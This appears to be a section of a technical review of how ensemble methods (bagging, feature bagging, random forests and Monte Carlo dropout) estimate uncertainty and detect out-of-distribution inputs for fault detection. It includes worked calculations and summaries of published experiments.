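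The result also holds for more recent networks. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, tested seven combinations of network and data set, covering photographs, film reviews and retinal scans. They gave more weight to members that improved the ensemble, and bagging lowered accuracy in all seven cases. For WideResNet, a large network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 83.0% to 81.2%. The drop was smallest on film reviews, from 87.2% to 86.9%.

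Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrapped ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines, even after they adjusted for the percentage of unique examples in each sample. Missing data can therefore explain why bagging does harm, but the extra variation does not seem to help even when the missing data is accounted for.

### Could these tests have missed a benefit?

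Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon and colleagues used small ensembles and low-noise problems, and evaluated predictions one input at a time. The last objection matters for OOD detection.

Suppose two readings come from the same unfamiliar condition. In one ensemble, half the members classify both readings as faults and half classify both as normal. In another, every member gives each reading a fault probability of 0.5. Both ensembles average 0.5 for each reading, so a test of single predictions scores them equally. But the first ensemble's joint prediction gives a probability of 0.5 to both readings being faults and 0.5 to both being normal, while the second's gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations. An OOD detector could use the disagreement among the first ensemble's members, and a test of joint predictions gives that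 ensemble a better score when the two readings have the same label.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also show that random starts do not always make ensemble members differ. Linear regression with squared error and a small penalty on large coefficients has only one best solution. Every member reaches it from any start, so the ensemble has no diversity. In that setting, they recovered the exact range of plausible solutions by adding random noise to the labels and pulling each member's coefficients towards a different random starting guess. This required knowing the noise level.

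One experiment tested whether bootstrapping improved neural network ensembles that already used random starting weights and "prior functions". A prior function is a fixed random network whose output is added to a member's output. For bootstrapping, each member trained on a random subset of the examples, with more weight on each to compensate for those left out. On CIFAR-10, with ten members, bootstrapping gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions. When members trained on only half of the examples, results got worse, even for joint predictions.

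Bootstrapping did help when the label noise differed between inputs. The researchers relabeled 25% of the images in five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with a class from the other five. Members that kept 75% or 90% of the examples now made better joint predictions than members without bootstrapping. Keeping 90% also improved predictions for single images. A plausible reason is that wrong labels affect members differently when they train on different examples, so the members disagree more where labels are unreliable.

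These results only partly support the objection. Bootstrapping helped networks when labels were noisy in some regions, but the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 matched those of the earlier studies. Disagreement caused by noisy labels also doesn't indicate that an input is OOD, and it could even cause false alarms on normal readings that resemble mislabelled ones.

### How much disagreement comes from the data?

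Accuracy aside, an engineer may want to know how much disagreement resampling adds to an ensemble that already has random starts. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* splits mutual information into two parts to measure this. The authors, Jain and Bates, make several resampled versions of the training data and train a deep ensemble on each version. Within one version, members differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of examples. The split is then

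mutual information = resampling part + seed part

The seed part is the mutual information within each version's ensemble, averaged over the versions. The resampling part is the mutual information between the averages of each version's members. Averaging the members removes most of the effect of the seeds.

For example, suppose that for one reading, two networks trained on one version predict fault probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and two trained on another predict 0.5 and 0.9. The versions' averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the overall average is 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit for the overall average, 0.88 bits for each version's average, and a mean of 0.73 bits across the individual networks. The resampling part is therefore 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits and the seed part is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits, for a total of 0.27 bits.

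The paper compares the two parts across the test inputs of four data sets and fits a line to find the typical ratio.

| Data set | Model | Resampling part divided by seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | Network trained from scratch | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (1.28 million photographs) | Network trained from scratch | 0.50 |
| ISIC (900 images of skin lesions) | Small network on top of a pretrained one | 0.55 |
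| AG News (120,000 news articles) | Fine-tuned language model | 0.42 |

Seeds contributed more to the mutual information than resampling did in every case. Their share was about 83% where the ratio of resampling's contribution to theirs was 0.21, and about 65% where it was 0.55. A deep ensemble trained on the full data ranked the test inputs in much the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96.

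The ratios may even overstate the effect of resampling. Averaging a few networks does not fully remove the effect of their seeds, and the remainder is counted as an effect of resampling. A simple calculation suggests that if resampling had no effect, the ratio would still be about 0.1 with ten networks per version and about 0.25 with the four that the paper used for ImageNet. This could account for up to half of the ImageNet figure.

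The researchers gave every example a random positive weight instead of leaving some out, as bagging in Breiman's sense does. They expected networks to learn better if they still saw all the data. The weights vary about as much as the number of times an example appears in a bootstrap sample, but they are almost never close enough to zero to remove an example. The results therefore show how much reweighting the examples matters. Removing a third of the examples could make members differ more, but would also make them less accurate. The paper compares the two parts on each data set's ordinary test inputs, so the ratio could differ on OOD inputs.

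Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, reached a similar conclusion for networks that predict a number. Their data came from an artificial curve, so they could draw new training sets instead of resampling one. They trained ten networks on each of 20 new data sets and used the variance of all 200 predictions as a reference. At almost every input, the choice of random seed contributed more to this variance than the choice of data set.

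Ordinary ensembles showed only part of the reference variance. With 100 training points, the reference variance was 0.041 on average, compared with 0.007 for a deep ensemble and 0.006 for a bootstrap ensemble in which each member's sample contained 60% of the data. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013, 0.004 and 0.003. The bootstrap ensemble showed less variance than the deep ensemble in both cases, even though its members differed in data as well as seeds.

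Jiménez and colleagues point out that a bootstrap sample can contain only examples already in the data set. If the engineer has no readings from some operating condition, resampling will not produce any. The deep ensemble's shortfall is harder to explain. It leaves out variation in the data, but if seeds are the larger source of variance, it should still have shown more than half of the reference variance. The averages may hide large differences between inputs, and the set-ups also differed in how long some networks trained.

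### Does the answer change for small data sets?

The particular sample of data should matter more when the dataset is small. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, measured the effect of the data in a simulation based on a large collection of protein measurements. They fitted one random forest to serve as the true function and another to set the amount of noise, so that they could draw new labels. They trained 50 networks on the same labels and another 50 on labels drawn afresh for each network. The first group varied only because training is random, so the extra variance in the second group came from the data.

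Below about 5,000 training points, the data contributed more variation than the randomness in training did. With more points, the data's share shrank but remained substantial. Only the labels changed while the inputs stayed the same, so the experiment does not measure variation from training on different inputs.

The 5,000 figure is not a general rule. In another experiment from the same paper, on Boston house prices, random training contributed a variance of 1.52 out of a total of 2.44, even though that data set has only about 500 cases. The balance presumably depends on label noise and how consistently the networks train, as well as the number of examples.

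Their results also show why plain bagging is a poor remedy for small data sets, where losing a third of the examples hurts most. In simulations based on eight data sets, bagged ensembles often had prediction errors about 20% larger than those of deep ensembles. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore designed a method that measures variation from the data without taking examples away:

1. Train each member on all the data, and save a copy of it when 70% of the training is complete.
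2. Use the finished member to generate new labels, adding as much noise as it has estimated for each input.
3. Retrain the saved copy on the new labels for the last 30% of the training.
4. Use the difference between the finished member and its retrained copy to estimate the variation from the data. The differences between the finished members give the variation from random training.

A network retrained from a saved copy will probably end near the same solution, so the difference reflects the new labels rather than a new random start. The ensemble averages the predictions of its finished members, which makes it exactly as accurate as a deep ensemble. It requires 30% more training and runs twice as many networks on each new input.

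The researchers judged the method by its 80% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time. They scored how far the intervals were from doing so, with zero as a perfect score. In the simulation based on concrete strength, the new method scored 0.026, a deep ensemble 0.082 and a bagged ensemble 0.33. The new method's intervals were better than the deep ensemble's on seven of the eight data sets.

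However, Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using their intervals to detect OOD inputs, and suggest combining the method with a separate OOD detector. The intervals can widen for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as noisier labels, and the assumptions behind them fail where there are few training examples.

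## What happens when each member sees only some of the features?

Feature bagging trains each member on all the examples but only some of the features. This avoids the main drawback of sample bagging for neural networks, which is that each member loses 37% of the examples. It can also keep the members from all depending on the same strong feature. But no member can respond to a change in a feature it never receives. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how many features reveal the anomaly and how redundant the features are.

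### One subset per member or a new one at every split?

The idea dates from 1995, when Ho, in *Random Decision Forests*, proposed building several decision trees in randomly selected subspaces of the features. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, used this procedure:

1. Draw a random subset of the features. Ho usually drew half of them.
2. Train a tree on all the training examples, using only those features.
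3. Repeat with new subsets until the ensemble is large enough.
4. For a new input, give each tree the features it was trained on, and average the trees' class probabilities.

In sample bagging, every member receives the whole input at test time. With feature subsampling, a tree gives two inputs the same output if they differ only in features it does not use. Ho considers this an advantage because each tree generalises in a different way. It is also a risk for a detector, since a fault may change only the features that a tree lacks.

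In his 2001 paper *Random Forests*, Breiman trains each tree on a bootstrap sample and draws a new random group of candidate features at every split, so a feature that is unavailable at one split may be available at the next. With 16 features and four candidates per split, a given feature is a candidate at any one split with probability 0.25, but at least once in ten splits with probability 0.94. The probability that two given features are each candidates at least once in those ten splits is 0.89. If each tree kept the same four features throughout, the ten-split probabilities would be 0.25 for one feature and 0.05 for two.

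The two methods differ less when the classes are easy to separate. A tree normally stops growing once each leaf contains a single class. If one split separates the healthy readings from the severe faults, the tree uses only one feature, however many were available.

Researchers use the name "random forest" for both methods. Jin and colleagues, for example, call their tree ensembles random forests but draw one subset of features for each tree.

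### What can a member detect with 8 or 14 of 16 features?

If each member receives k of d features, two members share k²/d features on average. In the two bagging ensembles that Jin and colleagues examined member by member, each member had 14 of the cooling machine's 16 features. Any two members therefore shared at least 12 features, and the expected average is 14²/16 = 12.25. With 8 features each, they would share 4 on average and might share none.

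If each member sees k of the d features, chosen at random, an anomaly confined to one feature is visible to a given member with probability k/d. Other anomalies show only in a combination of features. For example, the temperatures of the water entering and leaving a machine may both be normal while the difference between them is not. A member needs both temperatures to detect this, and the probability that it has both is k(k − 1)/[d(d − 1)].

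| Features per member | Average number shared by two members | Anomaly in one feature visible | Anomaly in a pair visible | Anomaly in a group of three visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 12.25 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 8 of 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

These probabilities are upper limits on detection, because a member may receive a feature and still ignore it.

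In the best case, a member outputs 1 for an anomaly whenever it has the features needed to detect it, and 0 otherwise. For an anomaly in one feature, giving each member 8 of the 16 features instead of 14 lowers the expected mean output from 0.88 to 0.50. It also raises the variance of the outputs from 0.11 to 0.25, but only because more members miss the anomaly. Members with all 16 features would all output 1.

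For an anomaly in a pair of features, the variance is about 0.18 with either 14 or 8 features per member, but the mean is 0.76 with 14 and 0.23 with 8. In an ensemble of ten members with 8 features each, at least one member has both features 93% of the time, but on average only 2.3 members do, and the others lower the mean.

Ho measured how often two trees chose the same class on test data. On a data set of printed letters, where each tree received 8 of the 16 features, two trees agreed on 66% of the letters, compared with 82% for trees trained on bootstrap samples. The random subspace forest was also more accurate. But on satellite images, agreement was almost the same for the two methods, 82% and 83%, so hiding half of the features does not always make trees more diverse than resampling the examples.

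Ho warns that agreement depends on where it is measured. Fully grown trees agree on their training examples by construction, but far from any example their boundaries can be arbitrary. Ho therefore avoided measuring agreement at random points far outside the data, where the trees could look less alike than they are on realistic inputs. An OOD detector needs this difference in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar regions, but Ho's evaluation on test data does not measure it.

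### When does hiding features help?

Hiding features can help when all the members would otherwise depend on the same strong feature. In Breiman's voting data, the task is to predict the party of 435 US representatives from their votes on 16 issues. A forest that used only one of these votes had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16. Trees that can always split on that vote tend to make little use of the others.

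A fault detector with one such sensor would miss any new fault that leaves that sensor's reading normal. Withholding the sensor from some members forces them to learn from the other sensors. If each member gets 14 of the 16 features, there is a 26% chance that all ten members of an ensemble receive the strong sensor. With 8 features per member, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Sampling features at each split can also help trees find a pattern that a stronger feature masks. In *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, Liu and Mazumder (2024) generated data in which the target rose steadily with one feature and dropped sharply when a second feature was between 0.60 and 0.65. Only about 5% of the examples lay in that band, and a tree needs two cuts to isolate it. Each split is chosen for its immediate gain, so trees that could always use both features split repeatedly on the first and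 used the second only near the bottom.

With little noise in the data, an ensemble of 500 such trees had a mean squared error of 0.046. When each split could use only one of the two features, chosen at random, the error fell to 0.029. Giving splits fewer candidate features can therefore lower the members' bias as well as raise it. The advantage shrank when noise obscured the band. It also depends on choosing features again at every split. If each tree used the same single feature for all its splits, half of the trees could not fit the band at all, and the band would appear at only half its depth in the average.

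Irrelevant features can mask an anomaly too. Suppose a detector scores a reading by its squared distance from the average healthy reading, and the sensors vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1. With 16 sensors, healthy scores have a standard deviation of 5.7. A fault that moves one sensor by 4 adds about 16 to the score, or 2.8 standard deviations. If a member uses 8 of the sensors, including the affected one, its healthy scores have a standard deviation of 4, so the same fault adds 4 standard deviations.

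Averaging the members' scores would lose this gain. The average squared distance over all sets of 8 sensors is exactly half the squared distance over all 16, so it ranks the readings in the same order. The ensemble benefits only if it gives more weight to high scores, for example by taking the highest one, or if the members' scores are not sums over features. Isolation forests and Lazarevic and Kumar's outlier detector, which both work without anomaly labels, also choose features at random.

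### When does it hurt?

As the table of probabilities shows, the main danger is an anomaly visible only in a combination of features. Ho suggests adding simple functions of the original features, such as the sums, differences or products of all pairs. If the engineer adds the 120 pairwise differences between the 16 sensors and gives each member half of the enlarged set, a member has a 0.5 probability of receiving the difference between the two water temperatures. Without the added features, a member given half of the sensors has only a 0.23 probability of receiving both temperatures.

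Having few informative features is another problem. If only two of the 16 sensors respond to faults, 23% of members with 8 features receive neither. Those members can learn only chance patterns, and they may disagree on healthy readings as much as on faults. In Ho's comparison on 14 data sets, the random subspace method worked best with many features and many examples, but it had no advantage over bootstrapping when both were scarce.

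Breiman tested forests on simulated data with ten classes and 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, each carrying only a little information. The lowest error any classifier could achieve on this data was 1.0%. The forests had about 2,000 trees or more.

| Candidate features per split | Average error of a tree | Error of the forest | Correlation between trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.0% | 0.045 |
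| 25 | 60% | 2.8% | 0.065 |

The most diverse forest did worst because its trees were too weak, although its error was still falling when Breiman stopped adding trees. On sonar data with 60 features, by contrast, using more than about four candidate features made the trees more alike without making them stronger, and error was lowest with about four to eight.

The best number of features therefore depends on the data. Liu and Mazumder found that adding uninformative features increased the share of features that each split should consider, and they warn that the common default of one third can be far too small. They recommend choosing the share on validation data. An engineer who has no examples of mild faults can validate only on severe ones, and the share that works best for those may not be the best for mild faults.

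### What do redundant features change?

Suppose the 16 sensors are eight pairs of duplicates. A member with 8 sensors misses a measurement only if it lacks both copies, so it has any given measurement with probability 0.77 instead of 0.50, and any two given measurements with probability 0.57 instead of 0.23. Withholding features therefore does less harm when they are redundant.

Duplicating sensors also makes the members more alike. Two members with 8 of these sensors each share, on average, 4.7 of the eight distinct measurements, or 59%. Without duplicates, they would share 25%. With 14 sensors each, a member has any given measurement with probability 0.99, so feature bagging creates almost no diversity. A strong sensor that has a duplicate is also hard to withhold, because a member will probably get at least one of the copies.

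Ho expects the method to work best when features are partly redundant, because each tree can then be accurate without the features it lacks. Exact copies of a feature are too redundant, since they give the trees no new information.

### What does stability imply for detection?

Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, study how much an ensemble's output depends on any one feature. Let f(x) be the output for an input x, and let f₋ⱼ(x) be the output after retraining without feature j. They define

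feature instability = (1/d) Σⱼ E[(f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))²]

The sum runs over the d features, and E is the average over the randomness in training. A method is φ-feature stable if its feature instability is at most φ². This mirrors an older definition, instance stability, which concerns removing one training example at a time.

Their main result for one subset per member applies to an ensemble with infinitely many members. If all outputs lie between −R and R, and each member receives a fraction q of the features, with q below 1, then

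feature instability ≤ [R²/(d − 1)] × [q/(1 − q)]

The bound holds for any data set, any input and any kind of member. To see why, we can split the members into those that have feature j and those that do not. The ensemble's output is q times the first group's average plus (1 − q) times the second group's. Retraining without feature j leaves only members of the second group, so the output changes by q times the gap between the two averages. The gaps for different features cannot all be large, because the variance of the members' outputs limits their combined size.

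With 16 features in total, the bound is 0.47R² if each member sees 14 of them and 0.07R² if each sees 8. Fault probabilities range from 0 to 1, so centring them on zero gives R = 0.5. The root-mean-square change from removing a sensor is then at most 0.34 with 14 features per member and 0.13 with 8.

Because the definition averages over features, an ensemble can satisfy the bound and still depend heavily on one feature. Suppose each member outputs 1 for a certain fault if its features include one particular sensor, and 0 otherwise. With 8 features per member, the ensemble's output is 0.50, and it falls to 0 when the engineer removes that sensor. Removing any other sensor only changes the output from 0.50 to 0.53. The feature instability is 0.017, the maximum the bound allows.

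The guarantee is weaker for random forests that draw features at every split, since changing one split can alter the ones below it. Ma and Sun analyse a simplified forest whose trees always split a feature's range at the midpoint, and bound the change in the sequence of splits that leads to an input. With 16 features and two successive splits, their bound is lower than the instability of a single tree only if the forest draws at most three features per split. With three successive splits, it is never lower. The real forest may still be more stable than a single tree, because the bound can overstate its instability.

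Stability is useful if a sensor is missing or the engineer leaves it out, but it does not show that a detector can recognise OOD inputs. An ensemble that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly stable but cannot distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones. Ma and Sun's measure is also based on the average output, so we cannot use it to tell whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments link feature instability to the gap between training and test error, not to OOD detection.

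Feature bagging can limit the response to a real fault, because when a fault changes only one sensor, only the members that receive that sensor can react. With 8 of 16 features per member, the mean fault probability can rise by at most 0.5 in a large ensemble. The same limit reduces false alarms when a single sensor drifts or breaks.

### A test with about 1,000 features

Das, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, tested feature bagging on simulated particle collisions, looking for rare ones that produce an unknown heavy particle. Their detector learns to distinguish a data set that may contain such collisions from a background set assumed to contain almost none. It gives a collision a high score if it looks more typical of the first set. The training data includes the anomalies, unlabeled, so they are not strictly OOD.

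The detector averaged 50 models, each made of boosted decision trees, which are trained in sequence to correct earlier errors. The full set had 1,034 features, most describing how energy spreads within the two main sprays of particles. In the random version, each model used only 22 features. Two were based on mass and always included, and the other 20 were drawn at random, ten from each of two families.

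Das and colleagues tested six kinds of signal and generated ten training sets for each amount of signal. They measured the weakest signal that would still reach five standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, so a lower figure is better. Signal strength is the number of anomalous collisions divided by the square root of the number of ordinary ones. The table shows averages over the six signals, first with an ideal background set and then with one taken from neighbouring mass ranges, which a real search could use.

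| Features | Ideal background | Realistic background |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard features | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| All 1,034 features | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 22 per model, mostly random | 0.41 | 0.58 |

A signal strength of 0.40 corresponds to roughly 140 anomalous collisions out of about 120,000. The random subsets needed only slightly stronger signals than the full set, and they cut the total run time by a factor of about 20. For one kind of signal, they did best of the feature sets tested, apparently because the useful features were easier to find among fewer alternatives.

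The larger of the two families had 978 features, and each model drew ten of them, so about 60% of that family would appear in none of the 50 models. The small loss in performance suggests that many features carried overlapping information, which agrees with the researchers' finding that highly correlated features did no harm.

The experiment shows that feature bagging can save a lot of computation with little loss in performance, but not that diversity improved detection. Das and colleagues did not report how much the models disagreed, and the models with all the features already differed in their random initialisation and their training-validation splits.

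### Why not drop pixels from images?

For images, feature subsampling would mean giving each member a random subset of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so this hides little of what the image shows. If an unfamiliar object covers 100 pixels and each member receives a random half of the image's pixels, each receives about 50 of the object's pixels. The members therefore receive much the same information.

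But missing pixels damage the small patterns that image networks rely on. Many networks first look for edges and textures in small patches, such as 3 × 3 pixels. If each pixel is kept with probability 0.5, all nine pixels in a patch are kept only 0.2% of the time. Even if 14/16 of the pixels are kept, a patch is complete only 30% of the time. A network can learn to cope with the gaps, but it loses detail and doesn't gain a distinct view of the object.

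Unlike a temperature sensor, which always measures the same quantity, a pixel also shows different things in different photographs. The one in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and fur in another. Sampling pixels can still work when the images are aligned, as with small images of handwritten digits from postal codes. On these, Breiman's forests, which drew new candidate pixels at every split, had an error of 6.3%, compared with 20.6% for their individual trees.

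For less uniform images, an engineer can sample features computed from the pixels. Breiman credits Amit and Geman with an early example from 1997, in which trees for recognising handwritten characters chose each split from a random selection of geometric features. Engineers can now pass the whole image through a pretrained network and give each member a random subset of the network's output features. These features may still be redundant, and every member misses whatever the pretrained network fails to capture. In a deep ensemble, every member sees the whole image, while dropout can switch off a network's inputs as well as its internal units.

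## What happens when network units are switched off at random?

Monte Carlo dropout creates an ensemble from a single network by randomly switching off different units each time it runs. Only one network has to be trained, but the ensemble's members share one set of weights and tend to make the same mistakes. In most comparisons, separately trained networks have given better uncertainty estimates. The members' disagreement also depends on how strongly an input activates the network, which is not the same as how unfamiliar the input is.

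### How does one network become an ensemble?

Each unit in a neural network computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. Dropout sets some activations to zero at random during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Engineers usually turn it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on to measure uncertainty. With the rescaling that is now common, the procedure is:

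1. Choose a dropout rate p, such as 0.1 or 0.5. For each training example, set each activation in the chosen layers to zero with probability p, and divide the remaining ones by 1 − p so that their expected values stay the same.
2. Train the network's weights in this way, with a new random pattern of zeros, or mask, for every example.
3. For a new input, run the trained network T times with a new mask each time.
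4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and use their variance or mutual information to measure disagreement.

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their graphs, but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. A detector may need more, because with few passes two inputs with the same true spread can receive quite different scores. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true variance with 10 passes and 14% with 100.

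### How large is the spread?

For a single linear layer, we can calculate the spread exactly. Let xᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢ its weight. Let zᵢ be 1 if the unit stays on, which has probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. The output of one pass is

y = Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ/(1 − p)

Each zᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing zᵢ by 1 − p divides its variance by (1 − p)², which leaves p/(1 − p). The units switch off independently, so their variances add:

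variance = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

If p = 0.15 and two units each contribute wᵢxᵢ = 1, the variance of the output is 0.15/0.85 × (1 + 1) ≈ 0.35. Both units are on in 72% of passes, giving an output of 2.35. Only one is on in 26%, giving 1.18, and neither is on in the remaining 2%, giving 0. The average output is 2, the same as without dropout.

| Contributions at p = 0.15 | Mean output | Variance |
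|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 2 units | 2 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 from each of 2 units | 0.2 | 0.0035 |
| 10 from each of 2 units | 20 | 35 |
| 0.02 from each of 100 units | 2 | 0.007 |

The variance grows with the square of the activations, and its formula has no term that compares the input with the training data. An unfamiliar input therefore produces a large spread only if it activates the network strongly. Units that learned to respond to patterns in the training images may hardly respond to an image without those patterns, in which case the passes will nearly agree.

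Dropout passes can even all give the same confident answer. Most layers add a constant, called a bias, that dropout does not change. If a fault detector's final layer has a bias of −5 and an odd reading produces activations close to zero, the fault probability is about 0.7% on every pass.

Large activations can also hide disagreement, because a classifier converts its output into a probability between 0 and 1. If two units each contribute 10, the probability is almost exactly 1 unless both are off. The variance of the probability is about 0.006, slightly less than the 0.007 for two contributions of 1, even though the variance before the conversion is 100 times larger.

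The formula is exact only for dropout before a final linear layer, but an experiment by Gal and Ghahramani suggests that deeper networks behave similarly. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and examined the predictions for later dates. Far from the data, the spread of the predictions increased in networks with ReLU units, whose activations can grow without limit, but remained bounded in networks with tanh units, whose activations stay between −1 and 1. The type of unit can therefore affect how the detector responds to distant inputs.

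### In what sense is dropout Bayesian?

A Bayesian model gives every possible set of weights a probability based on the data, and averages their predictions according to those probabilities. This distribution over the weights is called the posterior, and for a large network it is too complex to compute.

Gal and Ghahramani use dropout to approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions. Their approximation is the distribution that dropout produces, in which random columns of the learned weight matrices are zero. They show that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior. Each pass through the network uses a random draw from the approximate posterior, so the method is called "Monte Carlo" dropout, after the general name for estimation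 by random draws. When the network predicts a number, the total variance is the variance of the predictions across passes plus a constant for noise. The constant is the same for every input, so it does not affect which inputs look most likely to be out-of-distribution.

The main objection is that a posterior should become narrower as data accumulate, while the spread from a fixed dropout rate need not. Suppose a model estimates an unknown quantity from N measurements, each with a noise variance of 1. With little prior information, the posterior variance is about 1/N, or 0.01 after 100 measurements and 0.000001 after a million.

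Now suppose a network with a single weight w has to output 1 when its input is 1. Averaged over the masks, its squared error is

(1 − w)² + p/(1 − p) · w²

Noise in the measurements would add only a constant. The best weight is w = 1 − p, which gives a variance of p(1 − p), or 0.13 at a dropout rate of 0.15. The variance is the same after 100 examples as after a million. A larger network can reduce it by spreading a signal over more units, as in the last row of the table, but this reduction is not guaranteed to keep pace with the amount of data.

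Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation to the posterior has to depend on the data, so they find it more plausible to regard the passes as an ensemble if the engineer has not tuned the dropout rate on the training data. However, the weights do depend on the data and may partly compensate for the rate. When Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the two spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end.

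Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, offer some experimental support for the objection. They trained image classifiers on all of CIFAR-10 and on random subsets of it. Dropout members were equally diverse with 100%, 50% and 20% of the data, which they call "a significant flaw" because less data should leave a model more uncertain. But they measured diversity as the share of test images on which two members chose different classes, divided by the error rate. A single network's error rate rose from 4.8% with all the data to 17.7% with 20% of it, so an unchanged score means that the members disagreed on more images, roughly in proportion to their errors.

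One remedy is to let the network learn its dropout rates during training. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) did this for networks that predict the results of simulated bumper-beam crashes. The ranges from dropout covered all the true values, while ten separately trained networks understated the uncertainty by more than a factor of two in terms of coverage. However, ranges that are wider than necessary can also achieve full coverage. The test varied only two design features and measured the quality of the ranges, not OOD detection.

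### Why do the members resemble each other?

At a dropout rate of 0.1, two random masks both keep a given unit with probability 0.81, and at least one keeps it with probability 0.99. The masks therefore share about 82% of the units that either one keeps. For a dropout rate p, this share is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which falls to a third at p = 0.5. Ensemble members that use the same unit also use the same weights for it.

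Training makes the members still more alike. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that every unit has to work with any combination of the others because the masks keep changing. This pushes the different masks towards the same predictions. The members also share the same initial weights, whereas different initial weights are a major source of diversity in a deep ensemble.

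Suppose the network's average output for an input would vary across retrainings with a variance of 0.9, and the dropout masks add a variance of 0.1. The correlation across retrainings between two passes through the same network is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. By the earlier formula for correlated averages, averaging more passes shrinks the 0.1 toward zero but leaves the 0.9. The spread across passes reflects only the 0.1, so it greatly understates how much the prediction depends on the training run.

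Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of separately trained networks with those of networks sampled around a single training run. They produced some of the latter by applying dropout at various rates to a trained network. When they plotted the predictions so that similar networks appeared close together, the dropout samples clustered around the run they came from, while separate runs were far apart.

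A high dropout rate makes the sampled networks differ more but also makes them less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted disagreement with the original network against accuracy. At similar accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than the sampled ones. The gap widened on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

When members trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection), their probabilities diverged by 0.384 if they came from five separate runs, but by only 0.034 to 0.155 for four ways of taking members from a single run. Those four did not include dropout, so the figures support the general explanation but don't show how much dropout members would diverge.

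Wen and colleagues compared three methods on CIFAR-10 and found that dropout was the least diverse and separately trained networks the most. Their own method, BatchEnsemble, came between the two. Its members share a large set of weights, which each member multiplies by its own small set of learned factors. The ranking for accuracy was the same. On CIFAR-100, a single network classified 78.3% of the images correctly, dropout 78.9%, BatchEnsemble 80.3% and four separate networks 81.0%.

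### Is dropout on the inputs the same as feature bagging?

When dropout acts on the inputs, each pass receives a random subset of the features, as each ensemble member does in feature bagging. With the cooling machine's 16 sensors and a dropout rate of 0.125, a pass keeps 14 sensors on average, but only 29% of passes keep exactly 14. A fault confined to one sensor is visible on 87.5% of passes, which equals the share of members that receive that sensor on average when feature bagging gives each member 14 of the 16 features.

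Unlike a dropout pass, a bagged member can adapt its weights to the features it has. Suppose two sensors are duplicates and the output should equal their shared reading, which is 1. A bagged member that lacks one copy can give the other a weight of 1 and still be right. A linear model with dropout must use the same weights on every pass. At a dropout rate of 0.125, the best weights are about 0.47 each. With the standard rescaling of active inputs by 1/0.875, the output is 1.07 when both sensors are on and 0.53 when one is off. The passes therefore disagree on a familiar reading that a bagged ensemble would predict correctly. A network with hidden layers can partly compensate, but all its passes still share their weights.

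Engineers often shift each sensor's readings so that their average is zero, so a sensor that dropout sets to zero looks average. For a linear model, the variance formula then becomes a weighted squared distance from the average reading. Dropout on the inputs may therefore be more useful for detecting unusual readings than dropout on hidden units. It still misses changes in any sensor to which the model gives almost no weight, and it produces a large spread even for severe faults that were in the training data.

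### How does dropout compare with separately trained networks?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested deep ensembles and dropout on classes the networks had never seen. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, then trained others on house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10's photographs of objects. As they added members, the entropy of the mean output on unknown classes rose much faster for deep ensembles than for dropout. For some letters, the dropout network's entropy stayed close to zero, which means it confidently identified those letters as digits. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 for the digits, after finding that 0.5 did worse.

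Dropout was more competitive when the task was to predict numbers. It had a lower average prediction error than an ensemble of five separate networks on eight of ten standard data sets, although many differences were small. The ensemble did better on eight of the ten when the score also accounted for the stated uncertainty.

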